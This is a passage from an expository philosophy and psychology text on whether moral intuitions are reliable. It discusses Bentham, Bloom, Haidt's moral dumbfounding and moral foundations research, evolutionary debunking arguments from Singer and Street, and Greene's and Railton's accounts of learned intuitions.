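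This advice is close to reflective equilibrium, with sympathy as one of the things to be weighed. It has the same gap, because Bennett gives no rule for distinguishing Owen's case from that of the soldier who ought to keep fighting. Both men feel horror at real suffering. Their cases differ in what the wars were for, which a soldier can't learn from his sympathy for the dying.

### Bentham's argument against a common disgust

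Owen's and Finn's feelings were better than their principles, but in eighteenth-century England, most people's feelings about sex between men were worse than the conclusions they could have reached by thinking about harm. The law punished sex between men with death. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote an essay on the subject, *Offences Against One's Self*. He never published it, and it first appeared in full in 1978.

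Bentham asked whom the act harmed. If both men consented, it gave them pleasure and caused no direct pain to anyone. He then considered the indirect harms other writers had alleged. Some said it made men weak, but it had been common among the Greeks and Romans, whose armies were formidable. Some said it would reduce the population, but Bentham replied that on this reasoning celibate monks would deserve an even worse punishment. The remaining objection was other people's disgust, but Bentham thought that people move too easily from being disgusted by an act to wanting to punish those who enjoy it. If disgust were reason enough to punish someone, it would also justify persecuting people for their religion or their tastes.

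The disgust that Bentham criticised was a reaction to the act itself, unlike the disgust that psychologists have produced with foul smells. He looked for an injury that could explain the reaction and found none, so he treated it as a fact about the people who felt it. Like other debunking arguments, this one needs a moral premise, namely that an act which harms nobody is not wrong. Someone who thought that sex between men was wrong in itself could accept every fact in the essay and still reject its conclusion.

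Bentham's argument depends on feeling as well as reason, because it requires caring about the men whom the courts sentenced to hang. Disgust had kept most of his contemporaries from feeling sorry for these men, and thinking about harm was a way of drawing attention back to them.

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people would treat each other better if they relied less on empathy. He uses the word to mean feeling what another person feels, or what one imagines they feel, which is narrower than Bennett's sympathy. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He argues that it favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself, and that it doesn't respond to the number of people affected. It can also lead to cruelty, because people who feel a victim's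 pain may want to hurt whoever they hold responsible.

One of his examples is an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. About a third of those told to listen objectively did so, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine how Sheri felt. This is better evidence for Bloom's view than the gifts to Rokia, because helping Sheri clearly disadvantaged children with a stronger claim.

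Bloom recommends compassion guided by reasoning. By compassion he means wanting other people to do well without sharing their feelings. His argument is therefore compatible with most of Bennett's, since Finn can pity Jim without feeling what Jim feels.

Some psychologists reply that the limits Bloom describes are not fixed. In 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne reported that people felt less for eight suffering children than for one only if they expected a request for money. Cameron and Payne suggest that people turn their feelings down when they expect caring about a large group to demand a lot of them. If so, the limits come partly from how people manage empathy, and they could learn to manage it better. Related findings have replicated poorly, however, so a few laboratory studies are not enough to support this reply. It also does not explain the waiting-list result, in which the participants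 who tried hardest to feel for someone made the less fair decision.

Another reply is that reasoning needs a motive to start from. A person with no feeling for others could work out that one programme saves a hundred times as many birds as another and still see no reason to fund either. Bloom can agree, because he keeps compassion as the motive. The experiments on giving are too weak to settle the remaining dispute, which is whether people would still care about strangers if they stopped imagining how those strangers feel.

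### What such cases can prove

Bennett, Bentham and Bloom all rely on examples they chose. Finn's case shows at most that sympathy *could* be better than a person's principles. Twain invented him and could have written a chapter in which Finn's sympathy led to disaster. The evidence in a fictional case is the reader's reaction, which is another moral intuition. Himmler, Edwards and Owen were real people, but Bennett picked them because they illustrate his point. Nobody has collected a fair sample of historical conflicts between sympathy and principle and counted how often each was right, so we cannot tell from these cases which is more reliable in general.

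A single convincing case can still refute a general rule, whether or not the case is typical. If turning Jim in would have been wrong, then "always follow your principles" is bad advice. If hanging men for consensual sex was wrong, then "always trust your disgust" is bad advice too.

As Bennett admits, we judge these people right or wrong by present-day morality. He calls a morality bad only in the sense that he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he says he cannot prove that his own is better. Edwards would have classified the cases differently and drawn the opposite lesson about pity. The cases therefore give little help with questions that are still open, though not every classification is equally good. The condemnation of slavery, for example, has survived much more criticism than its defence did. Bennett thinks it incoherent to call the morality one accepts bad, but he is sure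 that his own could be improved. He would have to find out where without knowing in advance which side is right, whereas in Finn's case he already knows.

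## Surveys and interviews in moral foundations research

Bennett expected to find faults in his own morality, but the psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that people often manage this alone. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposed the social intuitionist model, in which quick intuitions cause most moral judgements. Reasoning usually comes later, when someone has to defend a judgement to other people. Haidt compares the person at that point to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

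Suppose a woman hears from a friend that a man called Robert has treated the friend badly. According to the model, four things can happen:

1. She feels at once that Robert behaved badly.
2. If someone asks why, she looks for reasons that support this judgement.
3. She offers the reasons to other people. If they change their minds, it is mainly because her words trigger new intuitions in them.
4. Her judgement also influences her friends without any reasons, because people tend to agree with those they like.

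Haidt allows for two rarer steps people can take privately. Someone may reason her way to a conclusion that contradicts her first intuition, mostly when that intuition is weak. Or she may imagine the situation from Robert's side and have a new intuition that conflicts with the first.

Other psychologists had assumed that reasons come before moral judgements. Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who condemned abortion generally thought life begins at conception. The researchers took this belief to explain the judgement. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief. He had interviewed Brazilians and Americans about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their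 judgements better than their answers about harm did.

If Haidt is right, much of what feels like private reflection is a search for supporting arguments. In a 1979 experiment he cites, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the evidence they agreed with and looked for flaws in the rest. Haidt expects correction to come mainly from other people, who can find the flaws a person overlooks in her own position, although agreement with friends spreads bad judgements as easily as good ones.

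### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

The best-known evidence for the model comes from interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students, reported in Björklund, Haidt and Murphy's *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). The interviews included the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, which Paxton and colleagues later used in their experiment. In the full version, the siblings also keep the night secret, feel closer afterwards and decide not to do it again.

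When a student condemned Julie and Mark, the interviewer argued back. The interviewer could answer an objection about birth defects by pointing to the contraception, and one about emotional harm by noting that the story describes none. At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end 32% did, and the rest still disapproved. Haidt reports that many people eventually say they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. He and his colleagues call this moral dumbfounding. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that some participants seemed flustered, while others calmly declared that it was just wrong.

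The 68% figure overestimates dumbfounding because it includes everyone who still disapproved, whether or not they had a reason left. The arguments also raised approval by 12 percentage points, so at least 15% of the students who first condemned the siblings must have changed their minds.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, noted that the original dumbfounding study had never been peer reviewed or directly replicated. In their own interviews, which used four stories, the rate of dumbfounding was 17% if they counted admissions of having no reason, and 9% if they counted bare declarations such as "it's just wrong". In two later computer tasks, 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample selected the option admitting they had no reason. Adding the declarations that people typed in their own words raised these figures to 32% and 24%.

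### Whether people believed the story

Some participants may have had reasons that they stopped mentioning. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, first tested whether people believed that the siblings came to no harm by asking 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, 25 to the claim that sex would not damage their relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

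Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. An interviewer told 19 of these 21 that, given the story, no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, though most dropped at least one of their reasons. Fifteen of the 21 also accepted the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These 15 looked dumbfounded, but all 21 said they could not believe the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer asked about this inconsistency, most explained that they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be harmed.

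Some of the reasons the students dropped were good ones that the interviewer had not answered. Driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely, because it could have killed someone. A student could similarly think that Julie and Mark took a reckless risk with their relationship, and that the good outcome did not make the risk acceptable.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to condemn the siblings. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 (29%) had condemned the siblings, compared with about 82% of the other 39. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, one withdrew her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. Only the fourth kept both his verdict and the beliefs that conflicted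 with it, so Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

This estimate is probably too low. McHugh, McGann and colleagues point out in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that confronting people with their inconsistencies also puts pressure on them, and that the count before the interviews was 4 in 53. They also object that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not show that a person's judgement depends on it. In their first study, they therefore credited participants with a reason only if the participants had mentioned it in their own words and later endorsed it. In a second study, they also checked whether participants applied their reasons about harm consistently in other situations. Few participants passed all three tests, and both studies found evidence of dumbfounding.

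These rules may be too strict in the other direction, since people can be guided by reasons they have trouble putting into words. The cause of dumbfounding, when it does occur, is also unclear. McHugh (2018), in the thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, tested two explanations in seven studies and found only weak evidence for them.

The verdict could produce the belief in harm. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues found that people tend to see harm automatically in supposedly victimless acts that they consider wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their interviews, but reply that someone who sincerely believes an act is harmful still has a reason to condemn it. That is true, but if the verdict produced her belief, convincing her that Julie and Mark are happy will probably not change her mind.

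A person with no reasons for her moral judgement may still be right, and intuitionists would say that she may also be justified. Dumbfounding is a bigger problem for someone trying to reach reflective equilibrium. If people often misidentify the source of their judgements, the principles they offer to explain those judgements may have little to do with what caused them, and refuting the principles will not test the intuition.

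### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaire

Reactions to harmless offences vary between groups. Royzman and colleagues asked 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. Only 27% called this morally wrong. In Haidt's earlier research, well-off people in Philadelphia also tended to accept such acts if nobody was hurt, while poorer people, especially in Brazil, condemned them. Haidt concluded that the poorer participants had a broader morality, which included respect for authority and tradition as well as concern about harm.

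According to moral foundations theory, moral intuitions fall into a few evolved kinds, called foundations: care (or harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its supporters later proposed a sixth, liberty, and accept that the list is probably incomplete.

The standard questionnaire has six items for each of the five foundations. For half of the items, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone was cruel. For the other half, they say how far they agree with a statement. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, gave it to psychology students in Britain, using a slider that they scored from 0 to 100. These are the average scores of the 66 students whose answers they kept, with an example of a statement for each foundation:

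| Foundation | Sample statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal." | 73 |
| Fairness | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." | 70 |
| Loyalty | "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself." | 51 |
| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." | 49 |
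| Purity | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." | 42 |

People on the political left usually give more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported this pattern in 2009, using large samples of internet volunteers. In their first study, 1,613 people rated how relevant various considerations were to their moral judgements. Liberals rated care and fairness much higher than the other three foundations, while conservatives rated all five more equally. Another study asked 8,193 people how much money they would want for doing things such as kicking a dog in the head, and the results were similar. Conservatives also valued care and fairness, and differed from liberals mainly in giving more weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

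### What the questionnaire measures

Haidt's own model casts some doubt on the relevance half of the questionnaire. If people cannot observe how they arrive at their intuitions, they may not know which considerations influence them. Someone who says that disgust is irrelevant to her moral judgements may still condemn Julie and Mark because they disgust her. Her answer would then be evidence of what she thinks ought to matter, which is closer to a principle than an intuition.

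Some items also have political or religious content. One authority item is about whether men and women have different roles in society, and one purity item is about whether God would approve of an action. Religious conservatives are likely to score higher on such items than secular liberals, even if both have equally strong intuitions about authority and purity in general. For example, a secular liberal might feel that dumping waste in an ancient forest defiles it, but no item covers this.

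Similarly, a low score on the original fairness scale need not mean indifference to fairness. A person who disagrees with the item about rich children's inheritances may care a great deal about fairness but understand it as getting what one has earned. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues published a revised questionnaire that corrects this ambiguity by replacing fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions). They developed it with data from 25 populations, and the main test of its structure had 3,902 participants in 19 of them. They found that the relationships among the foundations differed across cultures.

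It is also uncertain how many foundations the original questionnaire distinguishes. Surdina and Sanborn had each student complete it six times in a session of about 25 minutes and studied how the answers drifted. A statistical model that grouped care with fairness, and the other three foundations together, explained the changes better than one with five separate foundations. The students were nearly all young women, and two concerns can rise and fall together without being the same concern. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a person's five scores as measurements of five distinct things.

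Political opinions may also influence the scores rather than result from them. The questionnaire answers that Rehren compared with his dilemmas came from the political scientist Peter Hatemi and colleagues. Hatemi's team concluded in 2019 that people's political ideology predicted their later answers about moral foundations better than their answers predicted their later ideology. If so, some people may value authority because they are conservative, and others may play it down because they are liberal. Their answers would then be weaker evidence of an independent intuition.

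### From what people value to what is valuable

Even a perfect questionnaire would only measure which intuitions people have. Haidt says his model describes how people make moral judgements, not how they ought to make them. He adds that following moral intuitions often leads to bad or even disastrous results in public policy, and he hopes that understanding them will help people avoid mistakes. But neither his model nor moral foundations theory implies that people must correct their intuitions by reflection. Drawing a conclusion about what is right from the surveys requires adding a moral premise, and people have added very different ones.

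In his 2012 book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt uses the theory to argue for respecting all the foundations. He argues that conservatives understand, and liberals overlook, that loyalty, authority and shared ideas of the sacred hold communities together and restrain selfishness. This is a good reason to listen to conservatives before dismissing them. But the argument defends the foundations by their results, so it supports loyalty only where loyalty does more good than harm. It does not show that the feeling that an act is disloyal is evidence that the act is wrong in a particular case, such as when an employee reports her company's fraud to the police.

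Greene and the psychologist John Jost draw the opposite lesson. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene argues that social conservatives value their own group's authorities and religion more than authority and sanctity in general. Such values cannot settle a dispute with a group that has different authorities and a different religion. In 2014 Matthew Kugler, Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi reported that people who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity were more hostile to other groups and more supportive of discrimination, while concern for care and fairness was associated with less of both. They questioned whether psychologists should treat preferences that stem from authoritarianism as moral at all.

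These findings give some reason to distrust the three foundations, especially when an intuition favours one's own group. But the argument assumes that hostility and discrimination are wrong, which people judge mainly by care and fairness. A traditionalist could object that this uses two of the foundations to judge the other three. Care can also mislead. In Batson's experiment, it led people to move Sheri Summers ahead of children who needed treatment more. A correlation across a whole foundation is also weak evidence about any one intuition within it. People who think it wrong to betray a friend's secret need not defend racial discrimination, even if the same questionnaire scale would cover both attitudes.

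People can also use the findings as background information in reflective equilibrium, without deciding in advance for or against any foundation. Someone who feels that burning a flag is wrong could ask whether she would feel the same about another country's flag, whether anyone is hurt, and whether she would still object if her political allies did it. She might keep the judgement, or decide that burning a flag is rude but not wrong. If Haidt is right about private reasoning, she should also discuss the question with people who have different intuitions, because her friends will probably give her more reasons for what she already thinks. This use of the research is the easiest to defend but the least decisive, since two careful people could still give loyalty different weights.

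### Agreement about harm and disagreement about purity

Liberals and conservatives both think cruelty to the innocent is wrong, but they disagree much more about chastity. The surveys only partly support the conclusion that intuitions about harm are reliable and intuitions about purity are not.

Agreement on harm removes one sign of error, although people can agree and still be mistaken. Agreement is stronger evidence when it includes people with different religions, interests and upbringings, because fewer of the usual distorting influences could explain it. People also agree more easily on general claims than on particular ones. Almost everyone opposes harming the innocent, but people disagree about whether that principle covers a fetus, a pig or a civilian in an enemy country.

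If questions about purity have correct answers, people who contradict each other about them cannot all be right. For example, if 60 out of 100 people say that sex before marriage is wrong in itself and 40 say that it is not, at least 40 are mistaken, though the split does not show which side is right. But people's scores can differ without any contradiction. Two people can agree that chastity is a virtue even if one considers it much more important.

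Purity intuitions therefore have weaker support on average, particularly when they follow the teaching of the religion in which a person grew up, but they vary widely by topic. When Haidt and his student Matthew Hersh interviewed people about sexual morality, conservatives condemned more acts than liberals did. The gap was widest for homosexuality and much narrower for consensual incest, although psychologists often class both as matters of purity. The two topics also differ in whether people find harm when they look for it. Bentham looked for an injury that could justify hanging men for having sex with each other and found none, whereas most of Royzman's students expected Julie and Mark to hurt themselves or their family.

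## Evidence about how intuitions are formed

Someone who condemns homosexuality may discover that she does so mainly because her parents and her priest did. Whether this should shake her confidence depends on whether their teaching had any connection with what is actually right. Debunking arguments, which deny such a connection, usually take this form:

1. A particular cause leads people to hold a moral belief.
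2. That cause would have led them to hold it whether or not it was true.
3. So anyone who learns this is no longer justified in holding the belief, unless she has other support for it.

Psychologists and historians can investigate what causes a belief, but deciding whether the cause is related to moral truth depends on some prior view of what morality is or requires.

### Three debunking arguments

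Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, uses an argument of this kind against the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge. He argues that for most of human evolution, people lived in small groups and could only attack each other at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing, so they evolved strong emotional reactions to such violence. Killing with a railway switch has only been possible for a century or two, which is too short a time to have affected inherited emotions, so the thought of throwing the switch leaves people fairly calm. Singer sees no moral significance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a principle that justifies treating the two cases differently, and that pushing the man is right because one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

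In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) gives an evolutionary explanation of all evaluative attitudes. Natural selection favoured people who looked after their children, returned favours and avoided injury, partly by making them value these things. Street argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist has to explain how evolution's influence on our values is related to these independent truths, and Street thinks neither available answer works.

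If the evolutionary influences on people's values are unrelated to evaluative truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those values to be anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The realist could say instead that ancestors who recognised evaluative truths left more descendants. But a simpler explanation is that parents who cared about their children had more surviving children, whether or not caring about them is good.

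Street does not conclude that nothing is valuable. If what is valuable depends on what people value, as antirealists believe, evolution's influence on people's values doesn't stop them from knowing what is valuable. Her argument therefore gives no special reason to distrust the reluctance to push. Antirealists can accept the whole argument and keep the reluctance, as long as it fits with their other values.

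*Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) argues that people should rely more on conscious reasoning when they face unfamiliar moral problems. Greene compares automatic reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary photographs, and conscious reasoning to its manual mode, which is slower but more flexible. Automatic reactions draw on evolution, culture and personal experience. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar when none of these sources has given people enough experience of that kind of problem, and he thinks it would take a miracle for their automatic reactions to be reliably right about it. He argues that relying more on conscious reasoning in such cases favours certain forms of consequentialism.

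### Whether the brain scans matter

Singer's evidence included Greene's first brain scans and response times, which later research weakened. The philosopher Selim Berker argues in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that even good brain scans would make no difference.

Berker first sets aside some quick arguments that the reluctance to push someone off the footbridge is unreliable. One is that the reluctance comes from emotion, but many philosophers think emotions help people discern what is right. Another is that it reflects a crude rule of thumb. Psychologists can say this about errors in probability judgments because they know the correct answers, but people disagree about the correct answer in the footbridge case.

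The best argument Berker finds in Singer and Greene is that the reluctance to push depends on whether a killing is close and personal, that this is morally irrelevant, and that we should therefore not trust the reluctance. He points out that the argument is just as strong without any reference to emotion, evolution or the brain. It rests on the claim that closeness is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral intuition and not something a brain scan could show. A critic of consequentialism could argue in the same way that the intuition in favour of pushing leaves out something relevant, such as the fact that the people involved are separate individuals.

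Berker also doubts that closeness explains the reaction. In one of Kamm's cases, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will then ram into a bystander and kill him. Kamm thinks this is permissible, though the killing is about as close and personal as the one on the footbridge. Greene has since conceded that his original definition of a personal harm was wrong. Until someone identifies the feature people are responding to, nobody can say whether it is morally irrelevant. Thomson thought in 1985 that it was the infringement of a right, which hardly anyone would call irrelevant.

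Berker is right that the scans add nothing, but other experiments can still help, because people are poor at observing what drives their own judgements. In a 2009 study by Greene and colleagues, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, while 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Someone who learns that her verdict depends on this difference, and who thinks it shouldn't, has found a mistake by her own standards. Berker objects that the stories also differed in other ways. Even if physical contact explains the whole gap, more than a third of participants still rejected the trapdoor, so contact accounts for only part of the reluctance.

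### Whether the arguments undermine too much

Singer rejects the reluctance to push but keeps the belief that five deaths are worse than one. Berker replies that evolution presumably shaped that belief too, directly or indirectly. Evolution also shaped the abilities people use in mathematics and science, so if an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a belief, nobody could trust the theory of evolution either.

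Singer answers that evolution explains partiality much better than it explains impartiality. Natural selection favours concern for relatives, for people who return favours and sometimes for one's own group, but caring about strangers merely because they are human brings no advantage. He therefore calls the belief about five deaths a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more, "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", than anyone else's.

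Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek developed this answer in a 2012 article and a 2014 book. They propose trusting an intuition most when it seems self-evident after careful reflection, when other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and when it can't plausibly be explained as the product of evolution or another process unconnected with truth. They think impartial benevolence meets these conditions, but egoism and favouritism towards relatives do not. In their view, reason evolved because it helped people solve practical problems, but it also lets them grasp truths that never helped anyone survive, including those of advanced mathematics.

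Impartiality may have social and religious explanations. People who seem fair make attractive partners, so seeming impartial can benefit a person. Singer warned in 2005 that many intuitions about abortion and suicide survive from a Christian upbringing. Impartiality could too, since concern for strangers is a central Christian teaching.

In 2014 the philosopher Guy Kahane raised the more basic objection that impartial benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally but does not specify what is good. To get practical advice from it, Singer and de Lazari-Radek have to add a claim such as that pain is bad, and belief in that claim has an obvious evolutionary explanation. If they can defend the belief despite that explanation, a parent can try to defend partiality towards her children in the same way.

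The axiom also doesn't settle the footbridge case. Someone can agree that all six lives matter equally and still hold that nobody may kill one of the six to save the rest. To reach Singer's conclusion, that person would have to believe that only the total good matters, and many careful thinkers reject that view.

Critics make a similar complaint about Street. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common reply that her argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief. If so, it would be up to us whether fossils are a reason to believe in evolution, which seems absurd. Other realists answer her directly. Artiga argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) that the main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed.

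Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if a basic claim about value, such as that pleasure is usually good, is true or false. If it is true, evolution happened to push people towards a truth by making them like pleasure. If it is false, people are badly mistaken about value, and the realist should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. But his reply leaves realists with no independent way to find out whether the claim is true.

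### Intuitions that embody learning

Singer's argument depends on the reluctance to push being inherited. If people instead learn such reactions from experience, the reactions may contain useful information. The philosopher Peter Railton (2014) argues in *The affective dog and its rational tale* that the emotional system is a flexible learning system rather than a set of fixed responses to particular triggers.

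Railton imagines a defence lawyer in a murder trial with strong evidence and a careful, detached style. She starts to feel, without knowing why, that she is losing the jury. As the feeling grows, she drops her prepared manner, speaks from conviction, and wins. Her hunch came from years of watching how people react, not from reflex or argument. The philosopher James Woodward and the neuroscientist John Allman defended a similar view in 2007. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites them for the idea that emotional reactions can be harmless short-cuts. Woodward and Allman also collected cases outside ethics in which quick emotional judgements led to better decisions than deliberation did.

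In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed a more exact account, which borrows a distinction from computer science. A model-based learner builds a model of what causes what and uses it to work out which action will lead to the best result. A model-free learner attaches a good or bad value directly to an action, according to how that action has turned out before.

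Suppose a boy shoves his little sister three times. Each time she cries, their father shouts, and the boy feels terrible. If a terrible outcome counts as −10, a simple model-free rule for updating the value of shoving is:

new value = old value + 0.3 × (outcome − old value)

The model-free value of shoving starts at 0 and falls to −3 after the boy's first shove, −5.1 after the second and about −6.6 after the third. The numbers are invented, but an aversion can build up in this way without the boy remembering any particular shove. If a bicycle is about to hit his sister and only a shove will get her out of the way, the model-free value is still about −6.6, because it is attached to the action and not to its results. A model-based learner would foresee the collision and shove her.

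People use both methods, so the boy may well push her and feel bad about it. Greene (2017) describes a well-known laboratory parallel in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then let it eat until it wants no more and put it back with the lever. Under some conditions it keeps pressing, though it no longer wants the food.

Some evidence suggests that human aversion to violence works in this way. In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and colleagues had people pretend to hurt someone, for example by hitting an experimenter's artificial leg with a hammer. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than those of people who only watched or who made similar but nonviolent movements.

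Greene once suggested that people are born with a special aversion to personal violence. He now thinks that learning plays the dominant role, through systems that are not specific to morality. This undercuts Singer's claim that such reactions are inherited, but Greene does not think it vindicates the footbridge intuition. Learning produces good intuitions only if the learner has met a representative range of cases and received feedback that matches the values people care about. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not through a hole in the ice in Manitoba. Similarly, people learn to hate violence because it nearly always turns out badly. In the footbridge case, violence is stipulated to turn out for the best, but the learned aversion can't take that into account.

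This is a better argument than Singer's, because it explains why the reaction is usually worth having and why it might fail here. But it assumes that violence is wrong because of its results. If killing an unwilling man is wrong in itself, people have learned the right lesson from ordinary life, and it applies on the bridge as well. Greene also argues that people arrive at consequentialism when they apply model-based thinking to morality. But model-based thinking requires a goal and doesn't determine which one. A person could use it to make sure that she never kills anyone.

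### When experience produces skill

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that sophisticated learning lies behind moral intuitions but denies that philosophers may therefore appeal to them without giving reasons to trust them. A 2009 paper by Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein offers a way to look for such reasons. Kahneman had made his name studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts such as firefighters, whose quick judgements are often excellent. They agreed that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions:

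- **A regular environment**, in which the cues a person notices reliably go with what she is trying to judge.
- **Prolonged practice with feedback**, so that she has a chance to learn those regularities.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop skilled intuitions only when their environment has regular patterns and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but picking stocks does not, however many years someone has done it. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is skilled, so the certainty many people feel about the footbridge case is weak evidence that their intuition about it is reliable.

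**Noticing cruelty in a conversation** comes closest to meeting the conditions. When someone makes a cutting remark about a friend's weight, the friend may blush, go quiet or leave early. This feedback comes quickly, and most people have seen thousands of such reactions. The feedback is worse when people hide their hurt, when they are writing to each other, or when an observer doesn't understand how people in the speakers' culture tease each other. But people mainly learn from these reactions whether a remark hurts. Judging it cruel also involves judging that the speaker had no good reason to say it, which the friend's reaction doesn't show.

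A nurse can check some parts of her sense that a patient is being wronged more easily than others. For example, an experienced nurse might feel that a family and a surgeon have worn down an old man who has stopped objecting to an operation they want. She has met many frightened patients and can check part of her impression by asking him, alone, what he understands and wants. It is much harder for her to get feedback on whether it would be wrong to operate on a man who has given in. Experience in a hospital can also teach people to accept whatever the hospital does. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that 90% of doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors at a university hospital the same question in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Both groups had plenty of experience but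 they disagreed, so at least one had learned the wrong lesson from it.

Bioethics Today's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics* points out that medical ethics combines unfamiliar problems with highly emotional moments. A nurse who has spent her career on one ward may have sound instincts about frightened patients but no reliable ones about a treatment using technology that arrived last month.

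**A judgement about a billion future people** meets neither condition. Nobody has ever made a choice of this kind and then seen how all those lives went. People feel much the same about 2,000 birds as about 200,000, so their feelings are unlikely to differ much between a million people and a billion. Someone facing such a choice would do better to start from what she thinks about one person's life and reason explicitly about the numbers. She would still be relying on intuition, though about an easier case, and this approach wouldn't tell her, for example, whether a life that never begins is a loss to anyone.

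A fanciful dilemma such as the footbridge also fails, in this case because it removes the uncertainty that people have learned to expect. In Greene's 2009 study, participants who were not fully convinced that the push would save the five were more likely to condemn it. Berker notes that they were in effect judging a different case, and a sensible verdict on that case is no evidence about the one in the story.

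Intuition can suit some unfamiliar problems, however. Dale (2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity in *Neurons and normativity*, and chess illustrates one difficulty with it. A strong player may intuitively judge a position well even if nobody has ever reached it, because it contains patterns she knows. The footbridge case also has familiar parts, since everyone knows something about shoving people and about treating them as obstacles or tools. Whether the case counts as unfamiliar depends on which description of it matters morally, and Thomson and Greene again disagree about that.

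### What could count as feedback in ethics

A firefighter finds out whether the floor collapses and a chess player finds out whether she loses, but the most common feedback on a moral judgement is other people's approval or disapproval. This feedback is quick, frequent and fairly consistent, so people can learn very effectively from it what others approve of. A child in a slaveholding family had a regular environment and years of feedback, and she became skilled at sharing her neighbours' attitudes.

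Greene therefore trusts moral intuitions more on questions within a group than on questions between groups. Inside a group, people who lie, steal or break promises usually find out that they have harmed someone. On questions that divide groups, such as abortion or capital punishment, people instead learn which opinions make them welcome. Social approval and disapproval can still be informative. A friend's disapproval is excellent feedback when the friend has noticed something one missed, but it feels much the same when the friend wants conformity.

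The reactions of people affected by an act are less likely to reflect mere convention. Railton thinks this kind of feedback helped change American attitudes to same-sex marriage, as people learned that relatives, friends and colleagues were gay. Greene agrees but notes that gay people have an unusual advantage, because they are regularly born into families that disapprove of them, whereas a white couple with racist views will not unexpectedly have a black child. Many mistreated groups never have enough contact with those responsible to teach them anything.

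Even when someone is close to a situation, their reaction is direct evidence only of how they feel, not of whether anyone wronged them. A student may bitterly resent a fair grade, and a servant may have learned to accept treatment that nobody should accept. Animals can't explain their distress, and a person who works among distressed animals every day may stop noticing it. Eckl (2025), in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, argues that if moral thinking inevitably involves feelings, people have more need to re-examine those feelings.

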